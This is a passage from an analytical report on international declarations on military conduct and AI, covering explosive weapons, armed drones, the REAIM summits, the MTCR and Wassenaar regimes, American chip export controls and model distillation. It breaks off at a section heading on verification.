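In November 2022 states adopted a declaration in Dublin on the use of explosive weapons, such as artillery shells and aircraft bombs, in populated areas. SIPRI counts 90 endorsing states. They promise to restrict such use "as appropriate" when they expect it to harm civilians, to consider foreseeable indirect effects, such as the loss of a city's water supply, and to publish data on civilian harm where feasible. *The Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons*, by INEW, an international network of campaign groups, quotes Simon Coveney, then Irish foreign minister, as predicting that implementing the declaration "will change how militaries operate in populated areas".

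The Explosive Weapons Monitor, which does research for INEW, surveyed the 89 endorsing states in 2025, and 32 replied (Boillot, 2025, *An Assessment of Implementation of the Political Declaration*). The states that replied were probably among the more active, yet even they described few changes specific to explosive weapons. Austria's defence ministry had written an implementation plan. Switzerland had assigned responsibility for each paragraph of the declaration and surveyed its armed forces about their current practice. Italy had included the declaration in military directives, and the Belgian armed forces' legal department had sent out a circular. Many other states pointed to existing manuals and training on the law of war, some of which are not public. Article 36's *Baseline Study* (2026), written with the monitoring group Airwars for a workshop of military officers, observes that governments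 sometimes use such rules to justify "business as usual".

Nearly all the states that replied had appointed an official as a focal point for the declaration, often in the foreign ministry. In many countries the defence ministry and armed forces were hardly involved. The 2026 REAIM text also recommends a national focal point, but the experience with explosive weapons suggests that having one is weak evidence of what the armed forces are doing.

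Governments met in San José, Costa Rica, in November 2025 to review progress, which MAG, a mine-clearance charity, called "uneven". Part of the difficulty is practical. According to Article 36, states have asked for guidance on how to apply terms such as "wide-area effects" when choosing targets, and some find that the declaration's terms differ from those their armed forces use.

The wars of 2025 showed little sign of restraint. The Explosive Weapons Monitor recorded more than 22,600 civilian deaths from explosive weapons, 21 per cent fewer than in 2024, and attributed the decline largely to ceasefires in Palestine and Lebanon. Israel, which has not endorsed the declaration, was responsible for 56 per cent of the deaths. The number of endorsing states whose forces harmed civilians rose from five to eight: Cambodia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and the United States.

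Eight of the 29 states whose forces harmed civilians (28 per cent) have endorsed the declaration, compared with almost half of all states. This difference may be due more to which states choose to endorse the declaration than to any restraint it produces. A government that expects to shell cities has a reason not to join, and some endorsing states, such as Iceland, have no army.

The United States is a harder test because it endorsed the declaration and often uses force abroad. It had adopted a detailed plan for reducing civilian harm in August 2022, three months before the Dublin meeting. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) later examined the Pentagon's progress on the plan. According to Lawfare's summary, the Pentagon had hired staff and issued new policies by February 2025, but the Trump administration then cut the funding severely, and the Pentagon did not fully achieve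 any of the plan's eleven objectives.

In a letter about the 2026 war in Iran, senators wrote that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had reportedly overruled senior officers to make these cuts (U.S. Senate (2026)). In February 2026, an American airstrike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and reportedly killed 175 people, most of them children. Article 36 cites early evidence that the planners had used outdated maps that did not show the school. A fully staffed programme might have caught the mistake, but we can't know. The United States had already endorsed both the explosive weapons declaration and the Safe Schools Declaration.

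In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the programme with 70 staff, about 35 per cent of its former size. Defense One (2026) describes growing pressure from Congress and from within the military to restore it. Congress had written the programme into law, which gave these critics stronger grounds than the declaration did. The inspector general found that the Pentagon was violating federal law as well as its own policy, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. The declaration did not prevent the cuts, but domestic law at least made them harder to defend.

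### The 2016 declaration on armed drones

On 5 October 2016 the United States published a joint declaration on the export and later use of armed drones. It had the support of 44 countries at first and 48 by the end of the month, including Britain, Germany and Australia (Jensen, 2016, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*). China and Israel, two of the main suppliers, did not join, nor did France and the United Arab Emirates, which were important buyers. Russia and Brazil also did not join, according to VOA's *US, 40 Other Countries Set Rules for Armed Drones*.

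Quwa (2016), a defence news site, summarises the declaration's five general principles. States should apply international law when they use armed drones, export them responsibly, follow existing arrangements such as the MTCR, be open about their exports and keep discussing international standards. Each country kept its own rules. Army Times' *White House Rolls Out Armed Drone Declaration* quotes the arms trade specialist Rachel Stohl, who thought the text so weak that "sometimes doing nothing is better than doing something".

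A State Department spokesman said that the states endorsing the declaration on armed drone exports, and any others that wished to take part, would start meeting in spring 2017 to draft specific standards (AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016)). By September 2017, 53 states had endorsed the declaration, fewer than a third of the world's total. That month, campaign groups including Amnesty International were still asking for clear commitments and a process for reviewing how states carried them out. The planned standards do not seem to have appeared, and the governments involved have apparently never explained why.

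The most likely reason is that the United States lost interest. The Obama administration published the declaration three months before it left office, so the Trump administration inherited the talks. It wanted to sell more drones, and in 2017 it began trying to loosen the MTCR's rules on them. The absence of China and Israel would have made agreement difficult in any case. They were critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, because the endorsing states would have lost sales under stricter standards while China and Israel remained free to supply the same buyers.

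### Do meetings, secretariats and monitors make a declaration last?

Many campaigners believe a declaration's survival depends on the work that follows it. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, argues more broadly that commitments protect people only when lasting institutions support them. The three declarations fit this argument. GCPEA, which has a secretariat in New York, was five years old when states launched the Safe Schools Declaration at a conference in Oslo, and governments have since held four more conferences on it. Ireland, Norway and Costa Rica coordinate work on the explosive weapons declaration, and the Explosive Weapons Monitor reports on it every year. The drone declaration depended on the US government and seems to have had neither a secretariat nor a regular outside monitor.

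Switzerland offers more specific evidence that meetings matter. According to GCPEA, the Swiss government published a draft manual with new protection for schools just before the second Safe Schools conference, and finished it in the same month as the third. Officials may have treated the conferences as deadlines. Meetings can also reach the people who write military rules. Representatives of defence ministries and armed forces attended a 2016 workshop that brought together 14 of the 17 African states that had endorsed the declaration by then (GCPEA's *Meet on a Regular Basis to Review Implementation of the Declaration*). In *The Safe Schools Declaration*, Minor (2021) considers support from several ministries crucial, and rates practical exercises and toolkits among the most useful ways to encourage implementation.

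Three cases cannot establish that institutions make a declaration last, partly because governments set up institutions for causes they already care about. The subject of the declaration also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research that norms spread more easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, which applies much more obviously to schoolchildren than to the licensing of drone sales. Women's suffrage also spread quickly in regions where no international body was promoting it. Institutions probably help a declaration last, but they may not be necessary.

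Norway launched the Safe Schools Declaration, helps to coordinate the declaration on explosive weapons, and helps to fund research on how well states follow both. A change in Norwegian policy could therefore weaken the promotion and monitoring of these declarations. Norway's funding also gives the two monitors a reason to report success, although both have published figures that reflect badly on the declarations they support.

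### Would the active states have changed anyway?

Some of the most active endorsing states had started changing their policies before they endorsed. Denmark published its new military manual in September 2016 and endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration in May 2017. The American plan on civilian harm also predates the explosive weapons declaration. Counting such measures as results of endorsement exaggerates its effect.

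But the date of endorsement can also be misleading. The school guidelines had been available in draft since June 2013, so they could have influenced Danish officials long before Denmark endorsed the declaration. Governments preparing to accept the IMF's rules on payments similarly changed their policies early. The English translation of the Danish manual, published in 2019, cites the declaration as a source for its advice on schools. New Zealand's manual refers to the guidelines by name, and the UN mission's directive in the Central African Republic repeats much of their wording. These citations and the repeated wording are better evidence of influence, at least on documents, than timing alone.

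Whether declarations influence operations is harder to trace, because armies seldom record the buildings they decided not to occupy or the strikes they called off. The best evidence would be a case in which a commander gave up something useful and cited the rule as the reason. One incident in the Central African Republic comes close. After the UN mission there issued its directive, peacekeepers turned down an offer to use a school as accommodation.

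## Who endorses the declarations, and who stays out?

About a quarter of the world's states have endorsed either the US-led Political Declaration or the latest REAIM text, but no leading military power now actively supports either one. The United States has stopped work on its own declaration. Forty-five states have endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel have not.

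### How membership has changed

The US-led Political Declaration gained almost all its support within five months. Steene and Jenks count 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, including the United States. The website of Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, put the total at 47 later that month. It reached 51 by January 2024 and 54 by March, when the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 participants from 60 countries attended and planned three working groups. The March figure is the last firm count, but Israel has since joined, so the total should be at least 55 unless a state has left.

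The work stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Endorsing states can still follow the ten measures, but the United States no longer brings them together to discuss how to do so.

Support for the REAIM texts held steady and then fell. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported at the time that more than 60 countries backed the 2023 Call to Action, while RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives more than 50. In Seoul in 2024, 61 of the 96 states that sent representatives (64 per cent) endorsed the Blueprint for Action (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*).

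In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending (41 per cent) had endorsed the Pathways to Action when the summit closed on 5 February 2026. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and by July the list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45. Some governments were evidently just slow to endorse, but even if all 45 had attended, the share would be 53 per cent, well below Seoul's.

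Twenty-four of the 45 states that endorsed the REAIM text belong to NATO. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are also members but are not on the list, although the U.S. State Department (2023) had named Latvia and Lithuania as endorsers of its own declaration. Fear of Russia alone does not explain their absence, since Finland left the landmine treaty when they did and still endorsed the REAIM text. Delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. That could apply to these four, which depend heavily on American protection.

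### Where five military powers stand

| State | REAIM 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | REAIM 2024 | REAIM 2026 | UN resolutions on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Proposed it; stopped work in 2025 | Endorsed | No | For in 2024, against in 2025 |
| China | Endorsed | No | No | No | For in 2025 |
| Russia | Not invited | No | Not invited | Not invited | Against in 2025 |
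| India | No | No | No | No | For in 2024 and 2025 |
| Israel | No | Endorsed by 2025 | No | No | For in 2024 |

China endorsed the Call to Action but has never endorsed the US-led declaration. News reports often get this wrong, perhaps because the United States launched its declaration at the same summit in The Hague that produced the Call to Action. Reuters, for example, reported from A Coruña that China had stayed out of both earlier REAIM texts, which contradicts its own 2023 report.

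India has supported UN resolutions and stayed out of texts written by smaller groups. CENJOWS, an Indian military think tank, describes India's approach to REAIM as "wait and watch". India's ambassador told a UN meeting in June 2026 that human judgement must be preserved throughout an AI system's life (NDTV), so India does not reject the general idea. But it has objected to UN texts too. It voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict (India, 2025). In 2023, India and Russia were among the few states that voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

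Ynetnews reported that Israel attended the 2023 summit but declined to endorse the Call to Action because it feared a disadvantage against its enemies. Communications of the ACM's *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive* lists Israel among the states that refused the 2024 text, though it also lists Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Yet Israel told the UN in 2025 that it had recently endorsed the US-led Political Declaration and looked forward to future meetings. The Call to Action asked for less than the American text did, so Israel probably cared more about the sponsor than the content.

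The REAIM organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. At the UN exchanges in June 2026, Russia called the summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Russia might have stayed out even if invited. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, writing for C4ISRNET in 2023, thought Russia would refuse even a voluntary text because it wants no regulation of emerging technologies.

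### Why the United States and China refused in A Coruña

Neither government seems to have published its reasons for refusing the 2026 text. The best evidence for the American position is the explanation the United States gave in October 2025, when it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier. It said the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and American forces, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and accepted no limit on military AI beyond "any lawful use".

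These objections concern the UN more than REAIM, which Washington has not rejected in the same way. Washington still sent a delegation to A Coruña, though a much smaller one than to Seoul, and much of the text resembles practices the Pentagon had promoted. The refusal therefore probably reflected the administration's dislike of international norm-building more than an objection to any particular measure.

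China's delegation told the summit that weapon systems should always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role in governance, according to a foreign ministry summary translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Geopolitechs relies on Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*, for China's reasons for refusing to sign. Jin writes that Beijing found terms such as "responsible use" vague, feared that the rules would lock in the West's technological lead, and wanted room to develop its own systems. Jin adds that both China and the United States saw little value in signing a non-binding text.

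The last of these reasons is hard to reconcile with the others, because a text too weak to be worth signing would hardly stop China from catching up. Jin's explanation of the American refusal, that Washington prefers to write rules with its allies, is also only partly convincing. That was true in 2023, but by 2026 Washington had stopped work on the declaration it had written with them.

China had a more specific objection to the 2024 text, which it refused mainly because of the clause on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden. The 2026 text had no nuclear clause, but China still refused it, so meeting its stated objection was evidently not enough to win its endorsement.

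### Breadth against depth

A government will endorse a declaration if it expects the diplomatic benefit to outweigh the burden of the promise. Each additional demand adds to that burden and may lose some states, so drafters who want every state to endorse have to write for the most reluctant one. A declaration with more endorsements can therefore change the conduct of fewer states. Suppose 60 states endorse a weak text and 55 of them already do what it asks, while 35 states endorse a demanding text and 20 of them already do what it asks. If every endorsing state complies, the weak text changes the conduct of 5 states and the demanding text changes the conduct of 15.

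The US-led Political Declaration seems to have gained broader support by becoming less demanding, since no other state publicly joined until Washington had loosened the text. In 2024 CNAS described the declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus and pointed to new members as different as Japan and Libya. But the list also includes San Marino, which relies on Italy for its defence, so its endorsement adds to the total without affecting any significant military AI programme.

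The REAIM texts fit the trade-off less well. The 2026 document was the most concrete of the three and attracted the fewest states. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible limits and not holding themselves back while adversaries moved ahead. This dilemma applies more to a promise to give up a weapon than to a promise to test one, though rigorous testing can also delay a system that an army wants quickly.

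But the 2024 text was also more specific than its predecessor, and support did not fall then. The 2026 summit took place months later than planned, after the American government had changed and a dispute over Greenland had strained relations with Europe. Any of these could account for some of the lost support.

The organisers had already made the 2026 text less ambitious than their advisers had recommended. In September 2025, a commission of experts set up by the Dutch government to advise the REAIM process made five core recommendations. RSIS finds only two of them in the text, on ethical and legal principles and on human responsibility. The text left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. Even without these, it drew narrower support than the earlier texts.

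### Membership as a reward in the MTCR

The MTCR could ask more of new members because membership had benefits. Its early members did not apply the restrictions to one another, so the United States could keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain. Countries that wanted access to space technology had a reason to join, as Brazil did in 1995. Washington generally required new members to give up missiles above the regime's range and payload threshold. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland destroyed old ballistic missiles partly to join, according to *Looking Back*, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu's review of the regime in Arms Control Today.

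The regime grew from 7 members to 34 in its first twenty years. The first round of enlargement, from 1989 to 1993, went fairly smoothly. Russia joined in 1995 on three conditions: members would settle export disputes multilaterally, and Russia would get more opportunity to sell controlled items to other members and a say in the rules. Ukraine joined in 1998 but reserved the right to produce missiles, contrary to the American requirement. Sidhu concludes that enlargement eroded the entry standards and made consensus harder to reach on sensitive issues.

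China had promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines but refused to accept the stricter 1993 version. Sidhu thinks members did not invite China to join because they expected it to be even more difficult than Russia. Leaving China out protected the consensus but kept a major missile supplier outside the regime. India joined in 2016 as the thirty-fifth member and kept the long-range missiles that the regime had spent years trying to stop it from acquiring. By then membership was a reward for controlling exports and no longer required a country to disarm.

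Some of the slowness would have occurred even without enlargement, because members' commercial interests differed from the beginning. France and the United States were already arguing over rocket exports to Brazil when the group was small. But once the group had 35 governments, each able to block a change, the later American proposals on drones had little chance.

The military AI declarations offer no comparable reward and set no entry test. The US-led process offered training, exchanges between experts and help for states with little capacity, until Washington stopped it. A state that stays out loses little. Endorsing states could change this by sharing test facilities or data on failures only with endorsers that meet the declaration's standards. They would then have to choose, as MTCR members did, between holding to those standards and admitting a powerful state that wanted an exception.

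### Going ahead without the leading powers

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that middle powers should continue REAIM and not worry too much about whether Washington and Beijing take part. The Netherlands and other middle powers created the process, and it could take over the practical help that the US-led group used to provide. If they waited for American policy to settle, armed forces would meanwhile go on adopting AI with uneven rules or none. Kenya has since agreed to host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

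A group of allies can do useful work on its own. If a Dutch commander relies on a Spanish targeting tool in a joint operation, it helps to know which uses the Spanish forces tested it for. The 24 NATO members on the A Coruña list could agree to exchange their test records and refuse to connect systems that lack them. They would find it much harder to impose those terms on the United States, which supplies much of the technology and leads many of the operations.

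The declarations also can't do much to isolate states that refuse to endorse them. Campaigners can use a public list to see which governments to criticise, but a government that stays out of the 2026 text joins the United States, China and India. These are critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, and according to Just Security's article on the third summit, their absence makes a cascade of adoption harder to achieve. The MTCR's seven founders were also a small group, but they controlled much of the technology that other countries' missile programmes needed. The 45 states on the A Coruña list don't have that kind of control over military AI.

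Marijan argues against relying on a group of allies. Voluntary agreements and information exchanges are much easier among them, but the crises that need clear rules and open channels of communication are more likely to arise between adversaries. For example, a shared vocabulary for incidents between Spain and the Netherlands will not help an American officer interpret the behaviour of a Chinese drone.

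How much the missing powers matter depends on the measure. A committed minority of states can improve its own training and testing, but crisis communication and limits on weapons require the main rivals to take part.

Most states at the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva wanted a new UN process open to everyone. China supported one, Russia said it would not object if decisions required consensus, and the United States did not attend. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since either could block an outcome it disliked. The rule would also let either country stop the other states from agreeing on anything more demanding.

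## Could export controls back a declaration on military AI?

India has refrained from nuclear testing partly because other countries could cut off its civilian nuclear trade. A state that ignores a declaration on military AI risks nothing comparable. Governments could create such a risk by supplying AI technology only to countries whose armed forces meet a declaration's standards. The February 2023 version of the US-led Political Declaration had a line on applying its practices to exports, but the November revision cut it. The United States and its allies use the main export controls on AI to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, whatever China promises about its armed forces.

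### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the supplier arrangement most relevant to military AI. Thirty-three states founded it in 1996 to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), it now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and India, but not China. Its munitions list covers weapons such as missiles, tanks and aircraft. Its dual-use list has nine categories and already includes some semiconductors and the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips.

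Members apply the lists through national law, but each government decides whether to approve a sale. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, used to make cutting-edge chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was listed, but the Dutch government could still approve the sale, and the United States reportedly had to campaign against the licence. Members have long disagreed about which countries the controls should target. In 2000 William Reinsch, then the US official in charge of export controls, told the Senate that the other advanced economies saw China as "a market that they will service".

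Adding an item to the Wassenaar lists requires consensus. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* puts the delay for a new technology at up to three years. Russia has vetoed updates since invading Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The other members cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and the decision would need Russia's vote. The deadlock is only partial, though. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records small updates to the supplier arrangements' lists in 2025, but also several additions to the Wassenaar lists that Russia blocked.

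Other members have responded by adopting matching national controls. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan and several others introduced or expanded controls, many of them on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors. That September the United States created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies it covered. The EU's 2025 control list then added items that its member states supported but Russia had blocked. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that an update announced in September 2026 added some advanced computing chips and more chipmaking equipment.

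This is mildly encouraging for a declaration on military AI. Endorsing states could adopt matching export rules without waiting for the United States, China or Russia, and could offer one another easier trade as a reward. But the declarations describe conduct, which a list of controlled goods does not cover. To connect the two, a government would have to make its licences depend on how the buyer's armed forces train, test and review, which licensing officials would find much harder to judge than the speed of a chip.

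### What governments could control

| Item | How many suppliers? | Physical? | Can a seller tell military use from civilian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Few | Yes, but customers can rent their computing power from abroad | No: the same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system |
| Chipmaking tools | Very few, and only ASML for extreme ultraviolet machines | Yes, and they are large | No: a factory's chips go to all kinds of customers |
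| Model weights | Few for the strongest models, many for weaker ones | No | No |
| Finished autonomous weapons | Many | Yes, though the autonomy is in the software | Yes |
| Drone parts | Very many | Yes, and they are small | Rarely: hobby and farm drones use similar motors and cameras |

Export controls on chips or chipmaking tools can work because only a few countries supply them, but these goods are hard to recognise as military, so the controls affect hospitals and universities as well as armies. Controls on finished weapons affect only armed forces, but buyers can go to Turkey, Israel, South Korea or China instead. Drone parts are the least promising target. Tom Karako's essay for CSIS mentions the Western-made components that turn up in Russian drones in Ukraine despite export controls.

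Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a January 2025 rule in which the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a rule can do little about open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The threshold is also based on the amount of computation used in training, not on whether a buyer will use the model to sort medical records or to choose targets.

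Chip controls are also a weak way to back a declaration because some military systems need little computing power once they are in use. A state needs scarce chips to train the largest models, but it may not need them to put a small one on a weapon. In a 2024 paper, researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could then analyse live video and support targeting decisions even after losing contact with its operators, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

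### American chip controls on China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. A year later it extended the restrictions to more products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports that the Dutch government limited ASML's sales to China under American pressure. The Netherlands and Japan both expanded their controls in September 2024. Their help mattered because China could otherwise have bought Dutch or Japanese tools instead of American ones. The MTCR also worked best when the main suppliers cooperated.

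American policy then changed direction several times. The January 2025 rule also required licences for advanced chips across much of the world, but the Trump administration soon announced that it would not enforce it. In December 2025 Trump eased the policy on sales of Nvidia's chips to China. The following month the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party and checks on customers. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) adds that chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States for testing. That tariff would earn the government money from sales it had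 recently refused on security grounds.

The policy tightened again in 2026. In May the Commerce Department reminded exporters that Chinese-headquartered companies needed licences wherever they operated, a requirement that Quartz (2026) dates to November 2023. On 16 November it issued a broader rule (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). Shipments of the covered chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence because the chips might end up in China. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences or face possible restrictions.

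Chinese companies could rent computing power in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, so they did not always need to smuggle chips. While the 2025 rule went unenforced, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The evidence of smuggling is less clear. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* that the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a major buyer of Nvidia chips, in 2024. Megaspeed says it complies with all export laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department had not. The investigation and the dispute do not establish how many chips reached China illegally, but the known legal gaps were large enough on their own to weaken the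 controls.

The effect on Chinese AI is also uncertain. Chinese developers seem to be short of computing power. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on American models' answers is attractive because the result of a single expensive query can be used repeatedly. Yet Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones while the controls were in force. The controls have probably raised costs and slowed some work, but nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Most of this evidence also concerns commercial models, not weapons.

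### Copying a model through its answers

Chip controls do not stop a developer from training a model on a foreign model's answers. This technique, called distillation, uses answers from a strong "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and further trained one of Alibaba's models on them.

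In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

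The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, which is harder to establish than the copying itself. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain the mismatch. Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

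Military researchers use the technique too. Members of a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit could not safely give classified material to an outside model, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. The domestic model could run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was already an old model, so denying China only the newest systems would not have prevented this.

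Distillation does not give a student model all of its teacher's abilities, and the student's developers still need computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, argued that companies relying on distillation may struggle as American firms get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Detection falls mainly to AI companies because only text crosses the border, leaving customs officers nothing to inspect. The agencies advise the companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. Anthropic warns that distilled models may also lose the original's safeguards. An army that copied a model could therefore end up with a less safe system than one it had bought openly, contrary to the declarations' aims.

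### Denying technology to others is not restraint

The American controls limit what China can buy, but not what American forces can build. The November 2026 rule exempts American companies' data centres from the licence requirement in the five countries it singles out. A foreign supplier could in theory put pressure on the United States. For example, the Dutch government could block exports of chipmaking tools to any country whose armed forces do not test their AI properly. But it restricted ASML's sales because of American pressure, so it is unlikely to use the same controls against the United States.

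A supply that others can withdraw would strengthen a promise if somebody actually made it conditional. In the repeated game described earlier, two states kept a promise if d^k was at least 0.5, where d is the value placed on the next period and k is the number of periods before discovery. Suppose each state also receives technology worth b points per period until the other discovers that it has cheated. The condition becomes

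d^k ≥ 2/(4 + b).

When cheating is discovered after four periods, the lowest d that sustains restraint falls from 0.84 to 0.80 if the technology is worth 1 point per period, and to 0.71 if it is worth 4. Unlike the one-time loss of reputation considered earlier, the loss of the technology continues for as long as the supplier refuses to sell. Somebody must still discover the cheating, and the supplier must be willing to give up the sales.

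Attaching conditions to the supply of finished weapons and targeting software looks feasible. A buyer often depends on the seller for maintenance and updates, so a seller could ask for evidence of operator training and legal reviews, and stop the updates if the buyer abandoned them. Such a rule would apply to many armed forces that buy AI systems instead of developing them. But suppliers outside the group could sell to the same customers without conditions, a problem that also weakened the 2016 declaration on armed drones.

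Offering access to chips might work better than denying it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies support peaceful uses of nuclear and chemical technology as an incentive to take part. Access to chips could be a similar incentive for China, but only if China believed that keeping a promise about military AI would secure that access. The changes since 2025 give it little reason to believe so. Trump has used technology restrictions before high-level meetings with Beijing, and the conditions that Baker McKenzie lists for chip sales do not concern how China's armed forces use AI.

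### Do controls buy time or drive rivals away?

The best argument for export controls is that they give the United States and its allies time. If Chinese developers depend on renting foreign computers and copying American models, they may stay behind longer. But a delay helps a declaration only if governments use it to agree on rules, and the United States has stopped work on its own declaration.

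Critics reply that the controls make a shared agreement less likely. China's foreign ministry complained in 2022 that "certain countries" were turning supplier arrangements into a new COCOM, the Cold War body that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. The Star describes China's exclusion from Wassenaar as a driving force behind its pursuit of self-reliance in defence technology. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who predict that controls on chips will also push China towards self-reliance. Chinese state media have an interest in presenting the controls as futile, but buyers whom Washington refused do seem to have helped other countries' drone industries grow.

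The diplomatic record does not fit the critics' argument very well. China endorsed the REAIM Call to Action in February 2023, four months after the first sweeping chip controls, and refused the later texts partly because of a clause on nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the month of the distillation accusations, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That November, days after the new chip rule, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a television interview with Bessent reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China has also copied some Wassenaar entries, including drones, into its own control list, although it does not belong to the arrangement.

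These agreements ask for very little, so they are weak evidence about what China would accept if a text limited its weapons. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the November meeting. According to Jin Liang, Beijing objects that rules on military AI could lock in the West's technological lead, and this objection becomes more persuasive as the controls succeed. A country that is behind and expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits on military AI now, but it can still agree to a crisis channel, which would be useful whether or not it catches up.

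## Can anyone check what a military does with AI?

A supplier can punish a broken promise only if somebody discovers the breach, and outsiders are unlikely to discover most breaches involving military AI. They can read a published policy or find a large data centre, but they usually cannot tell what software a weapon is running, so nobody can reliably enforce a promise to keep a human in control of every strike. Verification matters much less for promises that a state benefits from keeping, such as training operators or maintaining a crisis channel.

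### One drone, two software builds

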